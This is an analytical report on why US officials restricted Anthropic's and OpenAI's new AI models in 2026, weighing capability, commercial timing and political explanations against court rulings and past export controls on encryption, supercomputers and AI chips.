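The threshold hypothesis fits the evidence better, mainly because of GPT-5.6. Officials extended their scrutiny to a second developer as soon as it had a comparable new model, as they had told Axios they would. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation offered afterwards. The hypothesis fits GPT-5.5 less well, and the same is true of Astra unless officials acted privately.

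A more flexible version of the capability explanation fits nearly every case. Officials might hold a model back until they think its safeguards and the government's own defences are good enough for its level of ability. Fable 5 would return after Anthropic added a classifier, GPT-5.6 would go on general sale after two weeks of testing, and Astra would need less delay because defences had improved over the summer. This is close to what the officials described in June, and it would be a sensible policy. But the explanation could fit almost any outcome, because outsiders cannot measure the state of the government's networks or how satisfied officials are with a safeguard.

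The executive order may make it harder to tell whether capability explains the restrictions, because it calls for a classified test to decide which models qualify for early review. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported around the start of July that the White House was hurrying to produce a more systematic approach, with CAISI and the NSA in central roles. If officials now have an exact threshold, developers may be able to learn it, while everyone else has to infer it from which releases are delayed.

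Even a published threshold would not explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. Capability predicts fairly well which new models American officials will want to see first, but much less well whether they will issue a request or an order.

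## Commercial timing and relations with the government

Officials sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, although the companies' models had similar abilities. The companies' circumstances may explain the difference. In June Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have given officials more leverage over it. It was also suing much of the government, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and officials could have resented the lawsuit.

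### The share sale and the launch

*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-June Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public as soon as the autumn, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A confidential filing lets the securities regulator review a company's accounts before investors see them. Lutnick's order came in a letter on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale and months before any share sale.

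People who find these dates suspicious may think officials chose a moment when Anthropic was least able to withstand a fight. Or they may think a launch leads to intervention because it puts a model in front of millions of people, some of whom find flaws, and officials react to those flaws whatever they think of the company. The dates may also have coincided by chance.

If officials wanted leverage, their messages from that week should mention the share sale. They should also have made demands unrelated to the flaw and treated companies with no share sale planned more leniently. If exposure explains the timing, officials should also act on other developers' launches, including those by companies with no share sale planned, and the action should follow a particular finding. If the timing was a coincidence, interventions should be no more common around business events than at other times, but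 checking this would require many more cases.

No official's message about the share sale has become public. Most of what Anthropic promised in the settlement had little to do with Amazon's finding, which fits the leverage claim, but switching off a company's best product gives a government leverage whether or not the company is about to sell shares. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also preparing a share sale by late August. If OpenAI had already started preparing in June, officials had the same leverage over both companies but used it only against Anthropic.

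The exposure claim is better supported, because people on both sides agree that officials acted after Amazon tested the newly launched model. The request to OpenAI also came at a launch. The main evidence against the claim is the report that the NSA wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

Coincidence is hard to rule out because so many dates could seem suspicious. In a hypothetical example, if a company launches five major models a year, a random day has about a 4% chance of falling in the three days after a launch. If court filings, hearings and funding rounds also count, bringing the total to twenty dates, and a match can fall within three days on either side, the chance rises to about 32%. In the real case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and on 10 June Anthropic asked a judge for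 final judgment against the government. Few people mention this court filing, although it was closer to the order than the launch was.

Whatever officials intended, the share sale probably did put pressure on Anthropic to settle. Semafor noted that week that it is hard to float a company near $1 trillion while one of its key products is off the market. The Pentagon's designation had much less effect on investors' expectations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a prediction market on Anthropic's value at its eventual listing. The designation cut the expected value from about $550 billion to $475 billion, but it recovered within a day or two. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also rose to first place in Apple's App Store that weekend. An official who wanted to hurt the share sale could have concluded that a procurement ban would do little and a shutdown might do more, but there is no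 evidence that anyone reasoned this way.

### Amazon's interests

Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Roytburg reports that it had committed up to $25 billion to Anthropic on top of its earlier investment, and credits Anthropic with more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. Amazon also builds its own models and sells those of Anthropic's rivals through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon will see Anthropic as "the enemy in many cases". Another analyst, Dion Hinchcliffe, thought Amazon was losing the race to build the best models and so would not suffer much if the leader had a setback.

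Amazon's financial stake in Anthropic makes sabotage unlikely. In March Astral Codex Ten estimated that stake at about 10%. At a valuation of $1 trillion it would be worth around $100 billion, so each 5% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $5 billion. Amazon would have to gain a great many customers for its own models from a short shutdown to make up for that. Amazon also told Anthropic about the flaw promptly, which a saboteur would have had little reason to do.

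Amazon had a third interest that gets less attention. It sells cloud computing to the US military and has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the administration. A company in that position would not want officials to learn later that it had known about a flaw and kept quiet. This motive explains a report to the government better than rivalry does, and it requires no ill will towards Anthropic. A developer whose investors do business with the government can therefore expect those investors to report problems to officials.

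### Ant Group's halted listing

China's treatment of Ant Group in 2020 is an example of government action timed to a share sale. Ant, the payments and lending affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, was due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November. It planned to raise at least $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality and regulators of stifling innovation. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong half. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month, citing Chinese officials, that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the listing.

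Most accounts treat the suspension as punishment for the speech, and the timing supports them, since it came ten days later. But regulators also had a legitimate reason to act at the last moment. Ant put up only about 2% of the money for the loans it arranged, and banks put up most of the rest. Draft rules published on 2 November would have required online lenders to put up at least 30% of such joint loans, so Ant would have needed far more capital and its shares would have been worth less. A regulator who expected those rules to take effect had to stop the sale before the public bought shares.

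Neither reason fits the June order well. An American official who wanted the most leverage from Anthropic's share sale would have waited until the autumn, when investors were about to set a price, and no official has described the order as a way to protect investors. The aftermath also differed, since Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023 and regulators fined the company 7.12 billion yuan that July, whereas Fable 5 was back on sale in under three weeks. In Ant's case, punishment followed public criticism within days, and the closest match in Anthropic's year is its February dispute with the Pentagon.

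### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always barred two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, and for a long time no one at the Pentagon seems to have objected. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin listed these facts, and most of those that follow, as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

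In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. It also thought that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

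The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company for permission if they needed an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael worried that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

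On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply goods the country needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

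Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Former CIA director Michael Hayden and a group of retired officers called the designation "a category error", as Cody notes.

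### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March and on 26 March won a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocks a measure while a case proceeds. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Lin had to decide what caused a government action, so her reasoning is useful well beyond this case.

To prove retaliation for speech, a company has to show that the First Amendment protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. The government argued that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the contract term. Lin replied that the question was instead what would have happened if Anthropic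 had refused the term but kept quiet about it.

She concluded that officials would probably have treated Anthropic more gently if it had stayed quiet. The two restrictions had been in force from the start without anyone calling the company a saboteur. In his memo, Michael attributed the rising risk partly to Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". The measures also went far beyond the stated worry about military operations, which the Pentagon could have addressed by no longer using Claude. Trump's ban, for example, would have kept the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website. At the hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and said he did not know why Hegseth had announced it.

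Lin also found that Anthropic had probably been denied due process, because it got no notice or chance to respond, and the Pentagon could hardly claim urgency while allowing six months to remove the software. She thought the designation probably also violated the statute, because the law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Anthropic had shown that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

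The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal while a related case went ahead in Washington. On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, which left only its argument that it could not trust the company.

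Hegseth made the second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under that law, and on 25 September a panel upheld this one by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even without a bad motive. Even if Anthropic has no kill switch, it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will want new versions. On free speech, the judges found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its views on regulation.

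Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms, and warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between giving in and being treated as a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a narrower set of threats.

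On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's judgment blocks one designation and the government-wide ban, while the other designation stands. The Ninth Circuit appeal was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

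The two courts disagree less than one would think from the headlines. Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term explains why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit upheld. Lin's account of a government making an example of a critic is a much better explanation for a ban covering the arts endowment, which the refusal does not explain.

On either court's account, Anthropic's position on safety led to the designation. The judges differ only over whether officials were reacting to the refusal or to Amodei's public defence of it. This is the clearest case of a safety policy leading to an intervention, although the policy concerned how customers may use the model, and Anthropic's testing and system cards played little part in the designation.

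### Was the June order retaliation?

Cody describes the designation and the June order as two parts of one attack on Anthropic. There is a reasonable case for that. The order came three months after the designation, hit the same company and did not restrict GPT-5.5. Hegseth publicly celebrated, recalling that his department had thrown Anthropic out and adding, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." Lutnick and Bessent, both central to the order, were defendants in Anthropic's lawsuit, and their departments had stopped using its models in March.

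Lin's method is a good test of this, though no court has applied it to the order. She looked at what came just before the punishment, which in February was Amodei's public refusal. In June it was Amazon's report. She also looked at officials' own words. In February, Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology under their own names. The complaints in June were mostly about Amodei's behavior on the telephone, although an anonymous source said the administration regarded one of Anthropic's reviewers as a "radical Democrat". Finally, she asked whether the measure went further than its stated purpose required. The order looks bad on this point because its ban on all foreign users went well beyond the stated worry about military intelligence services.

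Hegseth's department led the February dispute, while Commerce, the Treasury and White House staff handled the June one. Defenders of the administration can cite this difference, but the president announced the February ban himself and, according to a US official, told Lutnick to call Amodei in June. Relations had also improved between the two disputes, which strengthens the defenders' case because an administration seeking revenge would not normally ask its target for help. Lin's final ruling records that Amodei and senior White House officials had "productive and constructive" talks about Mythos on 17 April, and cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it.

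The worry about foreign access to Mythos also came before the launch. Accounts of that worry come largely from anonymous officials, and Anthropic disputes parts of them. But a grudge over autonomous weapons does not explain the interest in a South Korean telecommunications firm, or why officials limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later although OpenAI had given the Pentagon the contract it wanted.

The quick settlement is weaker evidence than it seems. The government made a similar argument about February, saying that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin answered that a quiet deal after a public punishment is what one would expect from officials who wanted to make an example of someone. The terms of the June settlement are more informative than its speed. Officials who were using the order to win the earlier fight would presumably have asked for something that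 helped them win it, but none of the published commitments concerns the two refused uses or the lawsuit. The government filed its own motion for judgment in that suit on 24 June, while the controls were still in force, and Anthropic won in August.

Revenge is therefore a poor explanation of why officials acted, but their history with Anthropic probably affected how they acted. Semafor reports that the company had dismissed White House concerns about Fable 5's guardrails, adding to a string of earlier fights. After February, officials could easily take a request from Anthropic for more time as another refusal, even if they might see the same request as caution when it came from a company they had good experiences with. Such distrust could lead officials to order what they would otherwise have requested, without intending to punish the company, and it would leave almost no written evidence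 for a court to find.

### Evidence from tariff exemptions

In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei told staff that Anthropic was out of favour with the government because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. One company's experience cannot show whether political support matters in general, but economists have studied a trade programme with thousands of decisions.

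When the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. Officials had wide discretion and gave little explanation. For *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies. Officials approved 1,022 of them, or 14.6%. The researchers matched the applicants to records of their lobbying and campaign contributions, then estimated how the chance of approval varied with a company's contributions, holding other features of the company and the application constant.

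Companies that donated more to Republicans were more likely to have tariff exemptions approved, while those that donated more to Democrats were less likely. A company whose Republican giving was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies, had a 3.94 percentage point higher chance of approval. The same increase in Democratic giving went along with a 3.40 point lower chance. Applied to the average approval rate, these differences give roughly 18.5% for the Republican donor and 11.2% for the Democratic one. Much of the giving came before Trump took office, so companies cannot have made those donations to buy exemptions from tariffs that did not yet exist. Donors may still differ from other companies in ways the data miss, for example by hiring better trade lawyers.

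The study is relevant to Anthropic because it covers the same president and a similar sort of decision, in which officials apply a vague standard to one company at a time and courts rarely interfere. It makes some political influence on export controls quite plausible, but is less useful for estimating the size of that influence. A tariff exemption is a favour that few people notice, and a company that fails to get one pays the same tariff as its competitors. The June order publicly singled out one company, which might make officials more careful, or might attract the president's attention and increase the role of politics. The study also measured only the effect of donations, and a public quarrel with the defence secretary could well do more damage than donating to the other party.

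Even within the tariff programme, political giving was a weak predictor of individual decisions. It raised or lowered the chance of approval by about a quarter, which is worth a lot of money to a company with many applications. But any single application from a typical Republican or Democratic donor was still more likely to be refused than approved.

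## Earlier controls based on technical capability: encryption, supercomputers and AI chips

Officials who ruled on tariff exemptions applied a vague standard, which left plenty of room for favouritism. Export controls on encryption, supercomputers and AI chips left less room because each set a numerical limit, such as the length of a key or the speed of a computer. A company could check its product against the limit before selling anything, and its reputation did not affect the result. But officials kept changing the limits, and politics and trade often influenced those changes.

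### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An attacker can try every possible key, so a key's length in bits is a rough measure of its strength. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

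Until the end of 1996 strong encryption was on the US Munitions List, with tanks and missiles, and exporting it required a State Department license. From 1992 companies could export mass-market programs fairly easily if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted with the export version, using spare time on computers at his own and nearby institutions.

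The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. It soon used 128-bit keys, and copies spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Zimmermann could have gone to prison for his conduct, but that conduct did not affect whether PGP needed a licence. The investigation didn't stop PGP because nobody could recall the copies already distributed.

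Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, was more cautious than Zimmermann, but the export rules treated their software alike. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment protects its publication. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, agreed. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling by two votes to one, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing could take place.

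### Why the government gave up the key-length limit

On 15 November 1996 President Bill Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list. In a memorandum, Clinton (1996) cited encryption's growing civilian use and the importance of the market to the American economy. But in his executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), he determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad. Export law normally made foreign availability a reason to lift a control, so he ordered that those provisions not apply to encryption. Commerce could still consider foreign availability but did not have to act on it.

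Under the new rules, for two years a company could export 56-bit products if it promised to develop key recovery, a system that would let the authorities obtain a user's key with legal permission. This is a rare case in which a company's behaviour affected its treatment under a capability control. But officials rewarded a promise to build something the government wanted, and a good safety record would not have been enough. Anthropic made similar promises in the June settlement.

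Key recovery was never widely adopted, and 56 bits soon looked weak as well. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. That September the White House announced that several industries could buy American encryption of any key length. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which became the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002, then wrote the change into its rules.

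The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) largely ended the key-length limit. From January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private buyers almost anywhere after a technical review, and could sell retail products to foreign governments too. Programmers could post open source code if they sent the Bureau a copy or the code's web address, which gave Bernstein most of what he had wanted. The Bureau kept the ban on exports to seven countries it considered supporters of terrorism.

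The Bureau wrote that companies feared the European Union would lift restrictions on its own encryption trade, and promised that American exporters would not suffer if this happened. The EU lifted the restrictions within months. The United States matched the European rules in October 2000 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2002). Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, later agreed to remove the key-length limit on certain products.

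Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open source software. The controls did not keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. But for several years they left many ordinary users outside North America with browsers limited to 40-bit encryption, and an intelligence agency that wanted to read their traffic might have considered that a success.

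### Supercomputers and the rising speed limit

Officials measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how the US Commerce Department divided countries into four tiers in 1996. Close allies needed no licence, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could expect to be refused one. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

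| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What needed a licence above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Supercomputers, under the first definition |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers, under a new definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Sales to civilian buyers in third-tier countries |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Sales to third-tier countries, civilian or military |
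| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | The same |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable with the rest, but the limit clearly rose greatly. Military buyers faced lower limits until 2000, and weapons projects needed a licence regardless of the computer's speed.

Officials raised the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. A Bureau of Export Administration official told Congress in 1997 that many if not most personal computers already exceeded the old limit of 195, and that high-performance video games might exceed 2,000 within a year or two. He said that controlling the computers weapons designers used would mean also controlling those sold at the "corner store", which he concluded was impossible.

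Two years later, export controls did restrict an ordinary desktop computer. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* reports that Apple's new computer was too fast for unrestricted sale in about 50 countries until the government raised the relevant limit in January 2000. Apple had done nothing to provoke the restriction and used it in an advertisement.

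Buyers' conduct mattered more than makers'. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence rules, and a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute. In November 1997 Congress responded to worries about such diversions with a law that made companies report planned sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries. Officials had ten days to object. To raise the reporting level, the president had to justify the increase to Congress and wait six months, which Congress later shortened to 60 days.

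The law did not slow the increases for long. Between August 1999 and January 2002, the limit for civilian buyers rose about fifteenfold. Chips would have improved only about threefold in that time if their capability doubled every 18 months, as the official who testified in 1997 had described. Companies were also putting more chips into each machine, which explains some of the difference, but the size of the increase still raises doubts about whether officials were only keeping up with technology.

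### Were comparable computers available abroad?

Officials justified raising the limit mainly by saying that other countries could get such machines anyway. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly checked this claim and found the evidence weak. In 1998 GAO's *Export Controls* reported that third-tier countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers had lost no sales there to foreign competitors.

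GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase to 190,000. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had written to request the increase. The president's report to Congress then predicted that ten named companies would sell machines of about this speed by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys, an American company, was producing one. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability because, its officials said, industry had already made its case informally.

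The increase also affected little trade. Commerce received 16 licence applications in 2001 for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one. The increase therefore mostly saved companies paperwork on sales that the government would have allowed anyway.

The State Department replied that countries could link ordinary computers into clusters, so controlling single fast machines no longer made sense. GAO pointed out that the Pentagon had concluded in October 2001 that clusters were less capable than single fast machines. The State Department was partly right about where the technology was heading. In 2006 officials set a new limit that took account of Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

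The 2006 formula also changed what officials measured. It multiplied a computer's speed by 0.9 if it used vector processors, a specialised design with particular military value, and by 0.3 if it used ordinary ones. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", where a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary machine at 2.5. Officials could keep controlling vector machines while lifting controls on more of the ordinary ones. They raised the limit again after a Wassenaar meeting in December 2009.

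The slower machines remained just as dangerous after the government raised the limit. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS computer. In 2001 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers, and that same year the export limit rose to 85,000. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 2002 level on the market and what they believed they could control, not on which military uses it would permit. A capability limit first based on an estimate of danger can therefore come to reflect what the government thinks it can still keep from others.

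### AI chips and designing to the limit

In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security sent is-informed letters to Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips. Nvidia told investors it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, which put about $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk. Six weeks later, on 7 October, the Bureau published a general rule. It has published no comparable rule for hosted models since its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

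The main October 2022 chip control covered only chips that reached two thresholds. The first was for processing power, which the Bureau calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The second was for the speed at which a chip exchanged data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's A100 met both. It performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992 against a threshold of 4,800, and it exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the speed the second threshold required.

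Nvidia responded with the A800, essentially the same chip with its data exchange slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, a similar version of the H100. Both were legal to sell in China. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange test and added a measure of processing power relative to chip area, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below 2,400, one of the revised rule's lower thresholds. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at calculation but had faster memory, which made it well suited to running a finished model.

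Nvidia was obeying the rules, but officials saw its redesigns as a way around them. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limit and it enabled AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." A company's conduct can therefore affect where officials set the next limit, even if the current rule doesn't take conduct into account. Nvidia's customers in China could reasonably say that by publishing a limit, officials invite companies to build up to it.

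In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, and days later the company announced that the government would grant the licences after all. The chip had not changed, and Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

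The administration went further in January 2026, when the Bureau replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Exporters had to certify that sales would not delay American orders and that shipments to China would not exceed half of comparable shipments to American customers. The chips also had to pass through a US testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff on imports is probably easier to defend in court than a share of export revenue.

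Foreign availability does not explain this change well. Under the Bureau's 2022 formula, the H200 scores nearly 16,000, more than three times the original limit. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s, over twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Supporters of the sales, including David Sacks, instead argued that a ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei and help it catch up. This argument concerns future availability and is similar to the one computer makers made in 2001.

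China then limited the effect of the American decision by discouraging companies from buying the H200, even though it beat the domestic alternatives, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*. They also argue that the chip controls backfired by pushing China to build cheaper, open models. Their evidence includes traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, where the share going to Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. The increase shows that these models are popular, but free weights and low prices could explain much of their popularity, and nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their makers had been able to buy every chip they wanted.

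### What predicted the first control, and what predicted its removal

These cases suggest that foreign availability, industry pressure and diplomacy predict when a government lifts a control. Capability predicts new controls partly by definition, since if a rule covers every chip that scores above 4,800, a chip's score determines whether the rule covers it. Capability is less useful for predicting when officials will write such a rule and whom they will target. Nvidia had sold the A100 for about two years before the letters of August 2022, so the chip's capability alone cannot explain their timing. Officials' worries about China's military better explain both the timing and the choice of destination.

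The second half fits the cases unevenly.

| Control eased | Comparable foreign products | Industry pressure | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 2000 | Widely available | Strong | Europe was about to ease its own rules |
| Supercomputers, 2002 | Mostly expected, not yet on sale | A letter led to the review | The United States moved before its partners |
| AI chips, 2025–26 | Weaker and in short supply | Strong | Trade talks with China |
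| Fable 5, 2026 | No known equal in cyber ability | Anthropic and security experts objected | Allies complained, but no known deal |

Industry pressure is the only factor clearly present every time controls were eased, but industry pushes for looser rules nearly all the time. Computer makers wanted looser rules in 1997, when Congress tightened them, and Nvidia opposed the 2023 revision that banned its redesigned chips. Predicting that controls would ease whenever industry complained would therefore have been wrong about as often as right. Pressure seems to work better once officials have another reason to give way, such as a rival's sales or a trade negotiation.

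Diplomatic pressure did not always favour removing controls. When the United States loosened its supercomputer controls in 1993, Japan protested and adopted a stricter limit than the American one. In 2002 the other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS when the United States moved to 190,000. They agreed to the higher figure that December, and the United States applied the agreed change a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003).

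Foreign availability explains why governments eventually abandon a limit better than it explains any particular decision, because officials often act on a forecast or a bargain before foreign products arrive. If officials apply a fixed capability threshold to AI models, they will probably have to raise it as foreign open-weight models catch up, whether or not those models are safe.

Fable 5 returned because of better safeguards and promises to the government, and foreign availability does little to explain it. The rival that Anthropic cited, GPT-5.5, is American, so Commerce could have restricted it as well, and Kimi K3 appeared only two weeks after the controls ended. Encryption companies had also won better terms with promises in 1996, but the limit on computers was based on performance, so a manufacturer's promises could not bring a 10,000-MTOPS machine below it.

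### How hosted models differ from shipped goods

The older controls had to work before a product left the country, because officials could do little afterwards. It took two years of negotiation to get the IBM computers out of the Russian weapons laboratory, and Russia moved them only to a commercial computing centre in the same town. By January 2002 American officials had more than 700 overdue checks on exported computers in China. Chips pose the same problem today. Nvidia has developed software that can report which country some of its newer chips are in, but the company says it cannot use the software to switch them off.

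A hosted model stays on servers that its developer controls or rents, so the developer can cut off access at any time. Anthropic did this within about five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. Officials therefore have less need to predict every danger before release, because they can act on a flaw that someone finds on the third day. This makes intervention harder to forecast, since a company whose launch draws no objection can still receive a letter later. A mistaken order is also easier to reverse, which may encourage officials to act on weaker evidence.

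The power to cut off access also makes an order more disruptive. Chinese companies kept the A100 chips they already had when Commerce restricted them, and people kept their browsers under the encryption rules, but in June 2026 customers lost a product in the middle of their work. Cutting off access also cannot recall anything the model has already written, so an attacker who had obtained a working exploit on 11 June would still have had it on 13 June.

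Officials also need a different kind of evidence for a hosted model. A company can calculate a computer's MTOPS from its design, and the figure changes only if someone upgrades the machine. Anthropic could change Fable 5's safeguards overnight, and officials could disagree with the company about how well they worked, whereas Apple and Commerce could not disagree in that way about the speed of a Power Mac. A developer's safety work therefore influences the outcome more than a chip designer's does, provided that officials accept the developer's tests.

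Satellite navigation is a closer precedent for a service that a government can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, and China built BeiDou. The June order prompted similar worries, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

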